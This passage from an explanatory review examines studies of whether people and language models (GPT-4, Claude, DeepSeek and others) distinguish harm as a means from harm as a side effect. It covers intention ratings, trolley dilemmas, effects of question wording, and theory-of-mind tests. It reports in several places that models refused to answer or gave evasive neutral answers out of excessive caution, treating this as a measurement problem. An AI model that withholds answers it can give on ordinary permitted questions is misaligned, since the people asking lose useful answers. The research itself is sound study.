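In the main experiment, 100 people recruited online each rated 16 stories from a pool of 80 (ten scenarios in eight versions), so each story received 20 ratings. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the agent "intended for the negative outcome to occur" and that the agent's action was morally permissible. The word "intended" suits a test of judgments about aims better than "intentionally". The table shows the differences in points, with 95% credible intervals, and includes the intention ratings that 100 people gave to the 2023 stories.

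| Difference | Intention, 2023 stories | Intention, 2024 stories | Permissibility, 2024 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.43) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Avoidable minus inevitable | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) |
| Acting minus omitting | About 0 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) |

People rated harm as only slightly more intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect. The difference of 0.19 is about 5% of the scale's range. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses as its benchmark a human gap between harmful and helpful side effects of 3.15 on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 32% of the range. The comparison is rough because the stories, participants and question wording differ. Still, it is surprising that whether harm is a means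 or a side effect should matter so much less to judgments of intention than whether the outcome is good or bad.

Fränken and colleagues also found that their effects were weak, and they suggest several reasons. Their scenarios vary much more than trolley problems do. The scenarios also include other people who could cause the harm, so a reader might assume that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

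The omission versions probably weaken the effect too. When Noor lets her colleague's renovation go ahead, losing the park is a means in her colleague's plan. Noor might want better facilities, or she might just dislike arguing with colleagues. Someone who paid close attention to Noor's aims would have little reason to rate this harm as more intended than a side effect. Half of the stories involve omissions, so the average of 0.19 may understate how much people distinguish means from side effects when the agent acts.

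Whether the harm came from an action or an omission made no clear difference to judgments of intention. People judged actions slightly more permissible than omissions, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The paper describes this difference as no credible effect, but the interval excludes zero.

### Why avoidable harm seems more intended

In the 2024 stories, people's intention ratings depended more on whether the harm was avoidable than on whether it was a means. This is odd if people judge intention by what someone aims at, because being avoidable doesn't make a side effect someone's aim.

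Whether harm is avoidable can matter when the harm is a means. If the farmer floods his barn knowing that a storm is about to drown the rats anyway, he must be trying to achieve something other than drowning them. Someone who judges by the agent's aims should therefore give inevitable harm lower ratings than avoidable harm when it is a means, but not when it is a side effect. The published analysis estimates one overall effect for each factor, so it doesn't show whether people followed this pattern.

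Another explanation, which also applies to side effects, is that a person's choice reveals more about her when the harm is avoidable. When the park will close only if Noor renovates it, an architect who hated upsetting people might leave it alone, so going ahead is some evidence that Noor doesn't mind upsetting them. If the city will close the park anyway, even the most considerate architect might as well renovate. As with the chairman, willingness to cause a harm is mostly evidence of indifference, but a small change in the suspicion that she intended it could be enough to move an average by a third of a point.

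People may also disapprove more of harm that didn't have to happen, and their disapproval may affect what they say about intention. Evitability also had a larger effect than causal role on the permissibility ratings, which fits this explanation.

The 2023 stories produced the opposite order for intention, with 0.33 for means and 0.13 for evitability. Those means stories contained worse harms, but Fränken and colleagues still found a difference of 0.31 after controlling for ratings of harm and good. The source of the inevitable harm may explain some of the change. In the 2023 stories, the outside cause was always another person who would do the same thing, such as a second strategist who would order the same killing, whereas in the Noor story it is a city mandate. Readers may have given the other person little weight because "someone else would have done it" is widely considered a poor excuse.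 Another possible explanation is that the 2023 instructions to GPT-4 were stricter about means, requiring the harm to come first and then cause the good. Nobody has tested either explanation, so we can conclude only that people respond to both factors and that the relative size of the two effects depends on the stories.

### What GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered

Fränken and colleagues gave the same 80 stories to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and to Claude 2.1. They set the temperature to 1 and collected 20 answers per story from GPT-4 and five from Claude. Both models rated harm as more intended and less permissible when it was a means, and also when it was avoidable. Neither model's ratings differed clearly between acts and omissions. People's intention ratings went in the same directions.

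Across stories, the models' ratings correlated positively with people's for both permissibility and intention, but less strongly for intention. The paper gives correlations of 0.63 for permissibility and 0.30 for intention, but it is unclear from the wording whether these compare the models with people or with each other.

The researchers attribute the lower correlation to a lack of variation in the models' answers. When asked about intention, the models often gave the lowest possible rating or a neutral answer, which the researchers regard as a refusal.

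Such answers make the average ratings hard to interpret. Suppose that a model gives the lowest rating, 1, for every side-effect story. When the harm is a means, it gives 1 on 80% of runs and the neutral 3 on the other 20%. Its average rises from 1.0 to 1.4, which is twice the difference that people showed, even though none of its ratings indicate that anyone intended the harm. The model might just give neutral answers more often when a story sounds worse. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how often a model gives a 4 or 5 in each condition.

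Evasive answers can also hide a real effect. If a model gives a neutral answer on 60% of runs regardless of the story, the difference between its average answers to two stories will be only 40% as large as the difference in its remaining answers.

The lowest rating is also ambiguous. If the residents' disappointment was a side effect, a judge who bases intention on aims should strongly disagree that Noor intended to disappoint them. A model that fine-tuning has made reluctant to accuse anyone would give the same answer. The researchers published the models' written reasoning, which might help distinguish these cases, although a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

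The 2023 results are further evidence that GPT-4 distinguished the two kinds of story. Fränken and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, told it to reason step by step, and set the temperature to 0. On the ten scenarios that people had rated, its intention ratings were 0.85 points higher for means than for side effects (interval 0.35 to 1.37) and 0.75 points higher for avoidable harm than for inevitable harm (0.25 to 1.27). Both differences are much larger than those in the human ratings. Claude 2 showed no clear pattern in 2023, and Claude 2.1's result comes from only five answers per story, so the evidence for Claude is much weaker than for GPT-4.

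GPT-4 had written the stories that it rated, and Fränken and colleagues warn on a conference poster that this can bias an evaluation. For instance, GPT-4 might have used more deliberate-sounding language whenever its instructions asked for harm as a means, and that language might then have affected its ratings. Claude 2.1, which didn't write the stories, gave ratings in the same directions, which is somewhat reassuring.

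### Whether Noor needs the harm

In the chain graph, the harm produces the good outcome. The Noor story doesn't fit this graph, because the building work improves the park's facilities and the closure only comes with that work.

According to the test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the harm in the published "means" version is a side effect. Suppose that better facilities are worth 10 to Noor and losing the park for a while is worth −3. Renovating is then worth 7, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the closure happens whatever she does, renovating is still worth 7, but doing nothing is worth −3. She has at least as much reason to renovate as before, so she doesn't intend the closure. If the closure itself produced the improvement, as in the chain graph, fixing it would give her the better facilities even if she did nothing. Doing nothing would then be worth 7, the same as renovating, so she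 would have no reason to act and would intend the closure.

The label has a reasonable defence, because the builders can't dig up the playground unless people stay out. The simplified instructions to GPT-4 that Fränken and colleagues print use "means" in this looser way, for a harm that the *action* requires. But even in this sense, Noor only needs the ground to be empty, and the renovation would go just as well if every resident were away for the summer and nobody was disappointed. The statement about "the negative outcome" doesn't separate the empty ground from the disappointment.

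This is the problem of closeness, which came up earlier with the footbridge. People who do harm rarely need the harm itself, only something very close to it. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him can escape a flood only by blowing him up with dynamite. They could claim that they intend only to clear the exit and merely foresee his death. Almost nobody accepts this, because blowing a man to pieces is hardly a different event from killing him. But if every harm that is certain to follow counts as close enough, all certain side effects become intended and the distinction disappears. If a harm counts only when the plan strictly depends on it, hardly anyone ever intends harm, and even the people in the cave don't intend to kill the man.

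An experiment can avoid much of this dispute by using stories in which the plan depends on the harm itself. Noor could close the same park in each story, but for a different reason.

| Why Noor closes the park | Does she need people kept out? | Does she need people disappointed? |
|---|---|---|
| Builders need room to improve the facilities | Arguably | No |
| The grass will recover only if nobody walks on it | Yes | No |
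| Annoyed residents will vote to fund a bigger park | Yes | Yes |

The residents' disappointment helps her get what she wants only when she wants their votes. A model whose ratings depend on her aims should therefore rate the disappointment as clearly more intended in that case than when she is waiting for the grass to grow. The grass case would also show whether a model can judge the two harms separately, if researchers asked about the closure and the disappointment in separate questions.

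The 2023 stories have similar problems. Jake, an urban planner, orders the demolition of a historical building to make way for a hospital. He needs the site cleared, but his plan doesn't depend on the city losing part of its history. The strategist story is a much better example of harm as a means, because the child's death secures approval for her mission. It is hard to imagine anyone giving approval on those terms, which may be why such clear examples are rare in realistic stories.

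The phrase "as a means to" could lead people and models to give higher intention ratings without working out what the plan requires. Researchers could test this by removing the phrase from a story where the harm is a means and adding it to one where the harm contributes nothing to the goal. If the ratings changed with the phrase, they would be weak evidence of how the model understands plans.

GPT-4 didn't reliably keep means and side-effect stories distinct when Fränken and colleagues asked for both in the same response, so they requested each kind separately. This left people to check only the first stage of the writing. In 2023, two of the researchers had independently checked all 50 scenarios and judged that about 90% had the right structure. Both were specialists who knew the intended label, and a plausible example can easily fail a stricter test, as the Noor story did.

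Writing a good example of harm as a means is harder than recognising one, so GPT-4 may still have understood the distinction when it read the stories. But older models also had trouble recognising the distinction in stories that psychologists had written.

### MoCa and judgments of permissibility

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral dilemmas from four published papers, along with 144 stories about what caused an event. For each dilemma, 25 people answered yes or no to whether the act was morally permissible. The researchers recorded up to five factors per dilemma: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent used personal force, whether the agent benefited, and whether the agent acted on the threat or on its potential victims. In one dilemma, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else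 in a building. Killing him is a means of saving the others and requires personal force, but he would die anyway.

In a side experiment, the researchers showed three older OpenAI models a few examples, then asked them to identify these factors in extracts from the dilemmas. The best of the three overall, text-davinci-002 from 2022, classified 58% of extracts correctly as describing a means or a side effect. It would have scored 62.5% by always giving the more common answer. It did better on the other four factors, including evitability (72%) and personal force (73%). The difference between a means and a side effect was unusually hard to recognise, at least for that model, even when it wasn't asked a moral question.

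The main analysis estimates how much each factor changes a model's judgment. For causal role, the estimate is

Δ = average P("yes") in side-effect stories − average P("yes") in means stories

where "yes" means that the act is permissible. If a model answers yes to 70% of the side-effect stories and 50% of the means stories, Δ is 0.2. If the distinction makes no difference, Δ should be about zero. The researchers call this quantity the average marginal component effect.

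Nie and colleagues tested models ranging from small versions of GPT-3 to Claude v1 and GPT-4, and found that none clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. Whether the harm was avoidable had a much clearer effect. GPT-4, Claude v1 and the model behind ChatGPT were considerably more willing than the other models to accept harm that would have happened anyway.

MoCa's result seems to conflict with that of OffTheRails, where GPT-4 rated harm as less permissible when it was a means. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so an update to the model can't explain the difference. The difference probably comes from their methods. OffTheRails compares versions of the same scenario, while MoCa compares dilemmas that differ in many other ways.

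Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 30 means stories involve pushing someone, compared with 5 of 30 side-effect stories. A model whose judgments depend only on pushing might accept 30% of the acts that involve it and 80% of the others. It would then accept about 47% of the acts in the means stories and 72% in the side-effect stories, so Δ would be 0.25 even though causal role had no effect on its judgments. Other combinations of factors could hide a real effect of causal role. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing dilemmas from several papers should mix the factors fairly randomly, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates.

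The set is also too small to detect modest effects. The labelling exercise used 48 extracts about causal role, 30 of one kind and 18 of the other. If the main comparison had a similar split, and answers had a standard deviation of 0.45 from story to story (typical for yes-or-no answers), the standard error of Δ would be

√(0.45²/30 + 0.45²/18) ≈ 0.13

The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.26 in each direction, so a model could be 15 percentage points more likely to accept harm as a side effect than as a means without the study showing a clear preference. A finding of "no clear preference" is therefore compatible with the modest effect in OffTheRails.

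MoCa also doesn't include questions about what anyone intended. A model could correctly identify a harm as a means and still judge it no differently from a side effect, as many consequentialists would. MoCa's result is therefore evidence about whether models apply something like the principle of double effect, but only indirect evidence about whether they can identify aims.

Overall agreement with people can be misleading even as a measure of moral judgment. GPT-4 had the highest agreement on the moral dilemmas, at 42%. People were almost evenly divided on 29 of the 62 dilemmas, and the researchers counted "not sure" as the matching answer for these. A model that always answered "not sure" would have scored 47%. On the dilemmas where most people agreed, GPT-4 usually gave higher scores to acts that people accepted than to acts they rejected, so it did better there than its overall agreement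 suggests.

Nie and colleagues also read a few of the models' explanations for answers that differed from people's. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1 seemed to apply fixed principles whatever the circumstances, and they tended to favour doing nothing even when acting would save more people. The researchers read only a small number of examples, but if this pattern is common, it would shrink the estimated effect of every factor, including causal role.

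### Newer models and datasets

The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier. A brief search in October 2026 found no OffTheRails results for later models, and no newer dataset that both varies causal role and includes questions about intention. This leaves open whether models that reason at length before answering would give fewer evasive answers, or answers that reflect the fact that Noor doesn't need anyone to be disappointed.

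None of the closest later studies both asks for intention ratings and varies whether harm is a means or a side effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* asks for intention ratings but uses only side effects. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses more than 600 trolley problems and classifies the reasons models give for their choices. The models appealed more to duties and rules when the scenarios were balanced, and more to consequences when they were imbalanced. A model that cites a rule against killing may be responding to the use of one person's death as a means of saving the others, or it may be applying the rule to any killing.

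## Trolley choices and what they reveal about intention

Several recent studies give models the lever and footbridge cases instead of stories like Noor's. A model that approves of pulling the lever and rejects pushing the man may be distinguishing harm as a side effect from harm as a means, but these two verdicts are weak evidence that it does.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave both trolley cases to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. They asked each model to analyse the dilemma and pressed it for a choice if it didn't make one. Seven models endorsed pulling the lever. Six of those rejected the push, while Gemini endorsed it because the numbers were the same. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case. Neuman and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced "the moral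 significance attached to personal force and intention".

A model that only counted lives would endorse both acts, so something else affected the six models' answers. It need not have been intention, because the push is also a physical assault and moves a person into the trolley's path instead of steering the trolley. The models could also be repeating the usual verdicts, since both cases are famous.

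The reasons the models gave don't settle the matter. In the summary by Neuman and colleagues, only Claude objected that the push uses a person as an instrument. The other five objected to intentional killing, direct killing, active killing or murder. Taken literally, Llama's reason ("do not actively kill") would also rule out pulling the lever, which Llama had just endorsed, because pulling it actively kills a man. The researchers warn that models may be repeating familiar discussions, and they recommend new stories that change one feature at a time.

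Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts, also rejected the push. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) suggests an even simpler explanation, that the wording may have been responsible, since "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch".

### Separating intention from physical force

Psychologists had the same problem with people's answers. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) addressed it in *Pushing Moral Buttons* by varying the features separately. They define personal force as force that comes from the agent's muscles and acts directly on the victim, such as shoving a man by hand or with a pole. Dropping a man through a trap door doesn't count, because gravity supplies the force.

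Their first experiment used four versions of the footbridge case. Joe pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, or opens a trap door with a switch that is either beside the man or far away. The man's body stops the trolley in every version, so the harm is always a means. People found pushing with the pole less acceptable than using the nearby switch (d = 0.40). Using hands instead of a pole made no significant difference, and neither did the distance to the switch. A judge can therefore object more to a push than to a switch even when the agent's intention is the same.

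In a second experiment, Greene and colleagues also varied intention. They used the loop case, where the side track rejoins the main one and only the man's body stops the trolley, and a companion case with a heavy weight on the track behind the man. The weight would stop the trolley without him, so his death is a side effect.

Two more cases involve personal force. A man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that diverts the trolley. Joe either knocks him off while running past, which the researchers count as a side effect, or deliberately pushes him out of the way, which they count as a means.

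| Case | Harm as a means? | Personal force? | Does Joe divert the trolley? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | No | No | Yes |
| Loop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loop with a weight | No | No | Yes |
| Trap door | Yes | No | No |
| Footbridge push | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running past the man | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing him out of the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lever case and the footbridge push differ in all three features, while the loop with a weight and the plain loop differ only in the first.

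In the second experiment, 366 people each judged one of the four cases. They rated pushing the man out of the way as significantly less acceptable than each of the other three acts, which didn't differ significantly from one another. Harm as a means and personal force each had a clear effect only when the other was present.

Greene and colleagues then reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Without personal force, the average was 4.25 for side effects and 3.58 for means, a difference of 0.67. With personal force, the averages were 4.53 and 2.92, a difference of 1.61. In this larger set, people seem to care whether harm is a means or a side effect even when nobody pushes anyone, though less. Hauser and colleagues had also used the loop pair, which produced the 16-point gap mentioned earlier.

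These cases are imperfect because Joe needs the man to be there in the plain loop, whereas on the narrow bridge the man is only in his way and Joe would rather find the bridge empty. Calling the push on the narrow bridge a means therefore depends on counting it as part of the plan, which is a looser standard than needing the victim. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, also acknowledges that the two factors don't explain why people judge the loop differently from the trap door, since both involve harm as a means without personal force. He notes that the loop has structural features more typical of side-effect cases.

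Still, these experiments are some evidence that people reject the push partly because of intention. Drawing the same conclusion about a model requires similar experiments on that model.

### Five recent models on the loop case

No study seems to have given recent models all of these cases, but one included the lever, the loop and the push. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems, to five models. He asked each model three times with its thinking mode off ("instant" mode) and three times with it on, and took the majority verdict. Instant mode gave these verdicts on whether the act was permissible:

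| Model | Lever | Loop | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first four models give the same answers on the lever and the push but differ on the loop. DeepSeek and Qwen allow Joe to use the man on the loop, so using harm as a means isn't enough to make them reject an act. They may be responding to personal force, to the combination of force and means, or to the difference between steering a trolley and moving a person. The trap door case would help to separate these explanations. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also one of the six models whose verdicts Neuman and colleagues attributed partly to intention.

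Claude's and GPT-5.5's answers fit an objection to harm as a means, but the two models may just be cautious. In the five trolley problems on which the five models disagreed, Claude rejected the proposed act every time, including in one about an autonomous vehicle, and GPT-5.5 rejected it in four. Models might also reject the loop because it is a more complicated rescue than the lever and seems less likely to work. Greene and colleagues found that people who expected worse results in real life gave lower ratings, even though the story guaranteed success. Adding the weight behind the man would test both explanations, because a model that objects to harm as a means should then approve, while a cautious model should still object.

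A consequentialist who recognized that harm was a means would give the same three approvals as Gemini, so those approvals don't show that Gemini fails to identify when harm is a means. To test that, researchers would have to ask Gemini directly whether Joe was trying to make the trolley hit the man.

A larger test could use the dilemmas described in *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study with human participants. The dilemmas vary in personal force, intention, evitability and who benefits.

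In Madur's study, thinking mode changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Gemini's one change was on a trolley problem that isn't in the table, so it still allowed all three acts listed there. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur treats this increase as only suggestive, because it wouldn't survive a correction for the many comparisons he made.

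Claude also thought much less than Qwen, using an average of 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, compared with 2,639. We can therefore infer little from Claude's stability about what it would conclude after a long analysis of whose presence on the loop is needed to save whom.

### Whether "using someone as a means" explains the verdict

In the responses that Madur prints, all four models that rejected the push objected to using the stranger as a means. These explanations can't all be taken at face value, because DeepSeek and Qwen both allowed the loop, where Joe also uses a man as a means of saving five people. DeepSeek's stated principle for rejecting the push was that using someone merely as a means is wrong "regardless of the consequences", and Qwen appealed to inviolable rights against being used in this way.

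The models may have missed that diverting the trolley onto the loop saves the five only if it hits the man. In that case, the principle could still explain why they rejected the push, and their mistake would be about the structure of the loop. Researchers could check by asking what would happen if the side track were empty. If a model answers that the five would die and still approves of the diversion, it isn't consistently applying the principle it gave for rejecting the push.

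DeepSeek also used the phrase in a scenario about theft. Its output permitted a desperately poor parent to steal from a supermarket, but described a middle-class professional who did so as treating the shop and its employees "merely as a means to an end". The phrase comes from Kant's moral philosophy, where it covers much more than harms that a plan requires. It can appear in a model's criticism of any selfish act, so counting its appearances doesn't necessarily measure judgments about a harm's causal role.

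GPT-5.5's reasons seem to match its verdicts more closely. Part of its explanation for approving the lever was that the worker there isn't used as a means in the same direct way. It then rejected both the loop and the push, as we would expect if this distinction affected its verdicts. However, a model that had learned the standard philosophical commentary could produce the same answers and reasons.

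Madur also asked the models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism or deontology. Turning on thinking changed this label in 9% to 19% of scenarios, and in every model it changed the label more often than the verdict. Two theories can support the same verdict, so a changed label needn't be false. But if a model switches theories but keeps its verdict, the theory it names is poor evidence of what produced the verdict.

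*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, by Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, is a much larger analysis of reasons, but its scenarios can't show whether models distinguish harm used as a means from harm as a side effect. The researchers presented 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. Nobody's death helps to save anyone else, so no harm is a means. Accordingly, none of the 16 kinds of reason in the researchers' classification concerns using a person as a means. The eight they count as deontological include treating people equally, protecting the vulnerable and obeying the law.

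The study does show how much a model's stated reasons depend on when it gives them. The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, for a score between −1 and 1. The average was 0.05 when models reasoned before choosing and 0.23 when they chose first and explained afterwards. Models that explained afterwards appealed more to consequences, yet they were less likely to save the larger group. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.64, versus 0.79 for models that reasoned first.

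This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the consequentialist reasons include a victim's remaining years of life and likely contribution to society. Even so, someone inferring a model's priorities from its explanations would reach different conclusions depending on whether the model gave them before or after choosing. Reasons given beforehand also correlated more strongly with the choices, which makes them more informative than later explanations. But the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

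*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,780 decisions from 14 models on 27 trolley problems, many of them comic. Every model pulled the lever in the original case, as did 73% of about 15 million online voters. But the models only decided whether to pull a lever, never whether to push someone, so even 27 scenarios leave out the comparison that matters for studying intention.

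### How wording can create or hide the difference

Researchers need to know that a model reliably treats the lever and the push differently before they ask why. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, endorsed both sacrifices more often than GPT-4o did. They named each dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent for the push. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and added other wordings, including one that described the scenario instead of naming it and one that named it but asked whether the act was morally permissible.

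The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers to the lever and then the push, with 100 runs for each figure.

| Model | Named, "Should I?" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 99 and 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 and 7 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 and 2 | 100 and 71 | 100 and 53 |
| o3 | 86 and 5 | 94 and 43 | 97 and 9 |

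GPT-4o's gap between the lever and the push is 14 points with the first wording and 100 with the second. GPT-4o-mini's gap is 100 points when the question describes the scenario and 8 when it asks about permissibility. Rewording the question doesn't change the causal structure of either case, so if the gap measured sensitivity to intention, that sensitivity would vary with the phrasing.

Part of the variation comes from refusals. With the first wording, o3-mini endorsed the push in 2% of runs, rejected it in 12% and refused to answer in the other 86%. Counting the refusals as noes would make the model look firmly opposed to pushing. When Himmelreich described the scenario, the refusals disappeared and most answers were yes. Perhaps naming a famous dilemma triggers a safety response, or perhaps it leads the model to repeat the usual verdict. GPT-4o's answers to the same question also changed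 over time, from endorsing the lever in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 to 14% nine days later, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version.

Madur found much more stability when he paraphrased whole scenarios. Each of his five models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording. But he always requested the same structured answer, and with his paraphrases he didn't test the switch from "Should I?" to "Is it permissible?" the way Himmelreich did.

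Models may also favour particular answers whatever the dilemma. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In those that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* describes a second study, with 490 people, in which all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". Rephrasing a question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical act stayed the same. Both biases persisted in more everyday dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

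These biases can produce opposite verdicts on pulling the lever and pushing the man even if they affect both cases equally, as one would expect when both are actions and both require a "yes". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's support is 2 for the lever and 1 for the push, and that it answers yes whenever support is above zero. Without any bias, it endorses both. A bias of 1.5 points against "yes" lowers its support to 0.5 and −0.5, so it endorses only the lever. The opposite verdicts look like the result of a moral principle, but the small difference in support behind them could have come from the violent wording alone.

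Researchers can check whether a model has a habit of saying yes or no by reversing the question, so that "yes" means doing nothing. Himmelreich did this for the lever. The two reasoning models never chose "Yes, don't pull the lever", which matches their earlier approval of pulling it. GPT-4o-mini chose it in 91% of runs, even though it had said yes to pulling the lever in all 100 runs of the ordinary question. Its approval of pulling the lever therefore seems to be largely a habit of saying yes. Himmelreich didn't reverse the question for the push, where a habit of saying no could be mistaken for an objection to using people.

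## Theory-of-mind tests of intention, knowledge and ignorance

In trolley stories, the person at the lever always knows who will die, but in most other situations a judge has to work out what the person knew. If the farmer who floods his barn has no idea that the water will run into his neighbour's cellar, the ruined cellar is an accident, not a foreseen side effect. The foresight judge described earlier would call the damage intentional only if the farmer expected it, so a model that followed foresight perfectly would still give wrong answers whenever it misjudged what he knew. Aims depend on knowledge too, since he can't ruin the cellar on purpose if it has never occurred to him that the water could reach it.

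Psychologists study such judgments with theory-of-mind tests, in which people answer questions about what a character believes, knows, wants or feels. The best-known kind is the false-belief test. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, she moves it to the green cupboard. Participants must say where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that she moved it. In the original 1983 experiment, none of the children aged three to four gave this answer, compared with 86% of those aged six to nine.

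Suppose Maxi's mother moves the chocolate because the blue cupboard is damp, knowing that he will be upset when he can't find it. Answering the false-belief question only requires keeping track of what Maxi saw, but deciding whether his mother intended to upset him also requires recognising that she expected him to be upset and moved the chocolate for another reason. A model could pass every false-belief test and still treat everything people foresee as something they want.

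### The faux pas test

In 2023, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave five kinds of theory-of-mind test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's chat model LLaMA2-70B (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 2024). The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" in which a character says something that isn't literally true. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. The study had 1,907 human participants, including those in follow-up experiments.

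The models and the people got almost everything right on the false-belief tests. When the researchers slightly changed these stories, such as by making the containers transparent, the GPT models did badly, but a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of the changes. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories. It scored clearly lower than people on faux pas, and GPT-3.5 got nearly every faux pas story wrong. LLaMA2-70B scored 100% on that test in all but one run, although it did worst on the others.

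In a faux pas story, a character says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. In one example, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The researchers asked whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and then whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. They scored only the second answer, which should always be no. Some people had answered no to the first question because they thought someone who had forgotten the relevant fact had done nothing wrong.

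The test is useful here because Lisa causes a harm she doesn't foresee, and the foresight judge and the valence judge disagree about such cases. The test has no question about whether she hurt Jill intentionally, but a model would need to recognise her ignorance to answer one for the right reason.

The GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt. When asked what Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew the relevant fact. Strachan and colleagues considered whether the models had failed to infer the speaker's ignorance, had generated several explanations without ranking them, or had found ignorance the most likely explanation but refused to commit to it.

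The researchers then asked the models whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly for every story. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases. GPT-4 could therefore infer the speaker's ignorance, and its low score on the original test came mostly from excessive caution.

This suggests a way to deal with the evasive answers that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave about harm as a means. Researchers could ask whether it is more likely that Noor wanted the residents to be disappointed or that she didn't, instead of asking how far a model agrees that she intended their disappointment. A model that was merely cautious might then give an informative answer.

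### Understanding or a fixed answer

Speakers in the faux pas stories never know the relevant fact, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues checked for this with six new stories, each with three possible remarks. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He was a shy boy who wrote poetry, but he has become much more confident. In one version, Amanda complains to him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, which suggests that she doesn't know who he is. In another, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does. In the third, she asks him where the bar is, which suggests neither.

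People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all answered "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B also answered "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, but it didn't answer "knew" significantly more often when the remark implied knowledge. The researchers conclude that its perfect score may have come from a tendency to attribute ignorance.

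The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The Bayes factor was 0.56, so the data were less than twice as likely if the clue made no difference as if it did. LLaMA2-70B also responded to the faux pas itself, so it wasn't giving the same answer to every story.

A more obvious habit appears in the answers about whether anyone said something they shouldn't have. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

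| Who answered | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Remark implying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B classed even a question about where the bar was as offensive. Every story in the original test contains a faux pas, so a model that tends to find offence will appear socially sensitive. Testing side effects with only harmful stories could create the same problem, because a model that found fault with everything would seem to recognise each harm.

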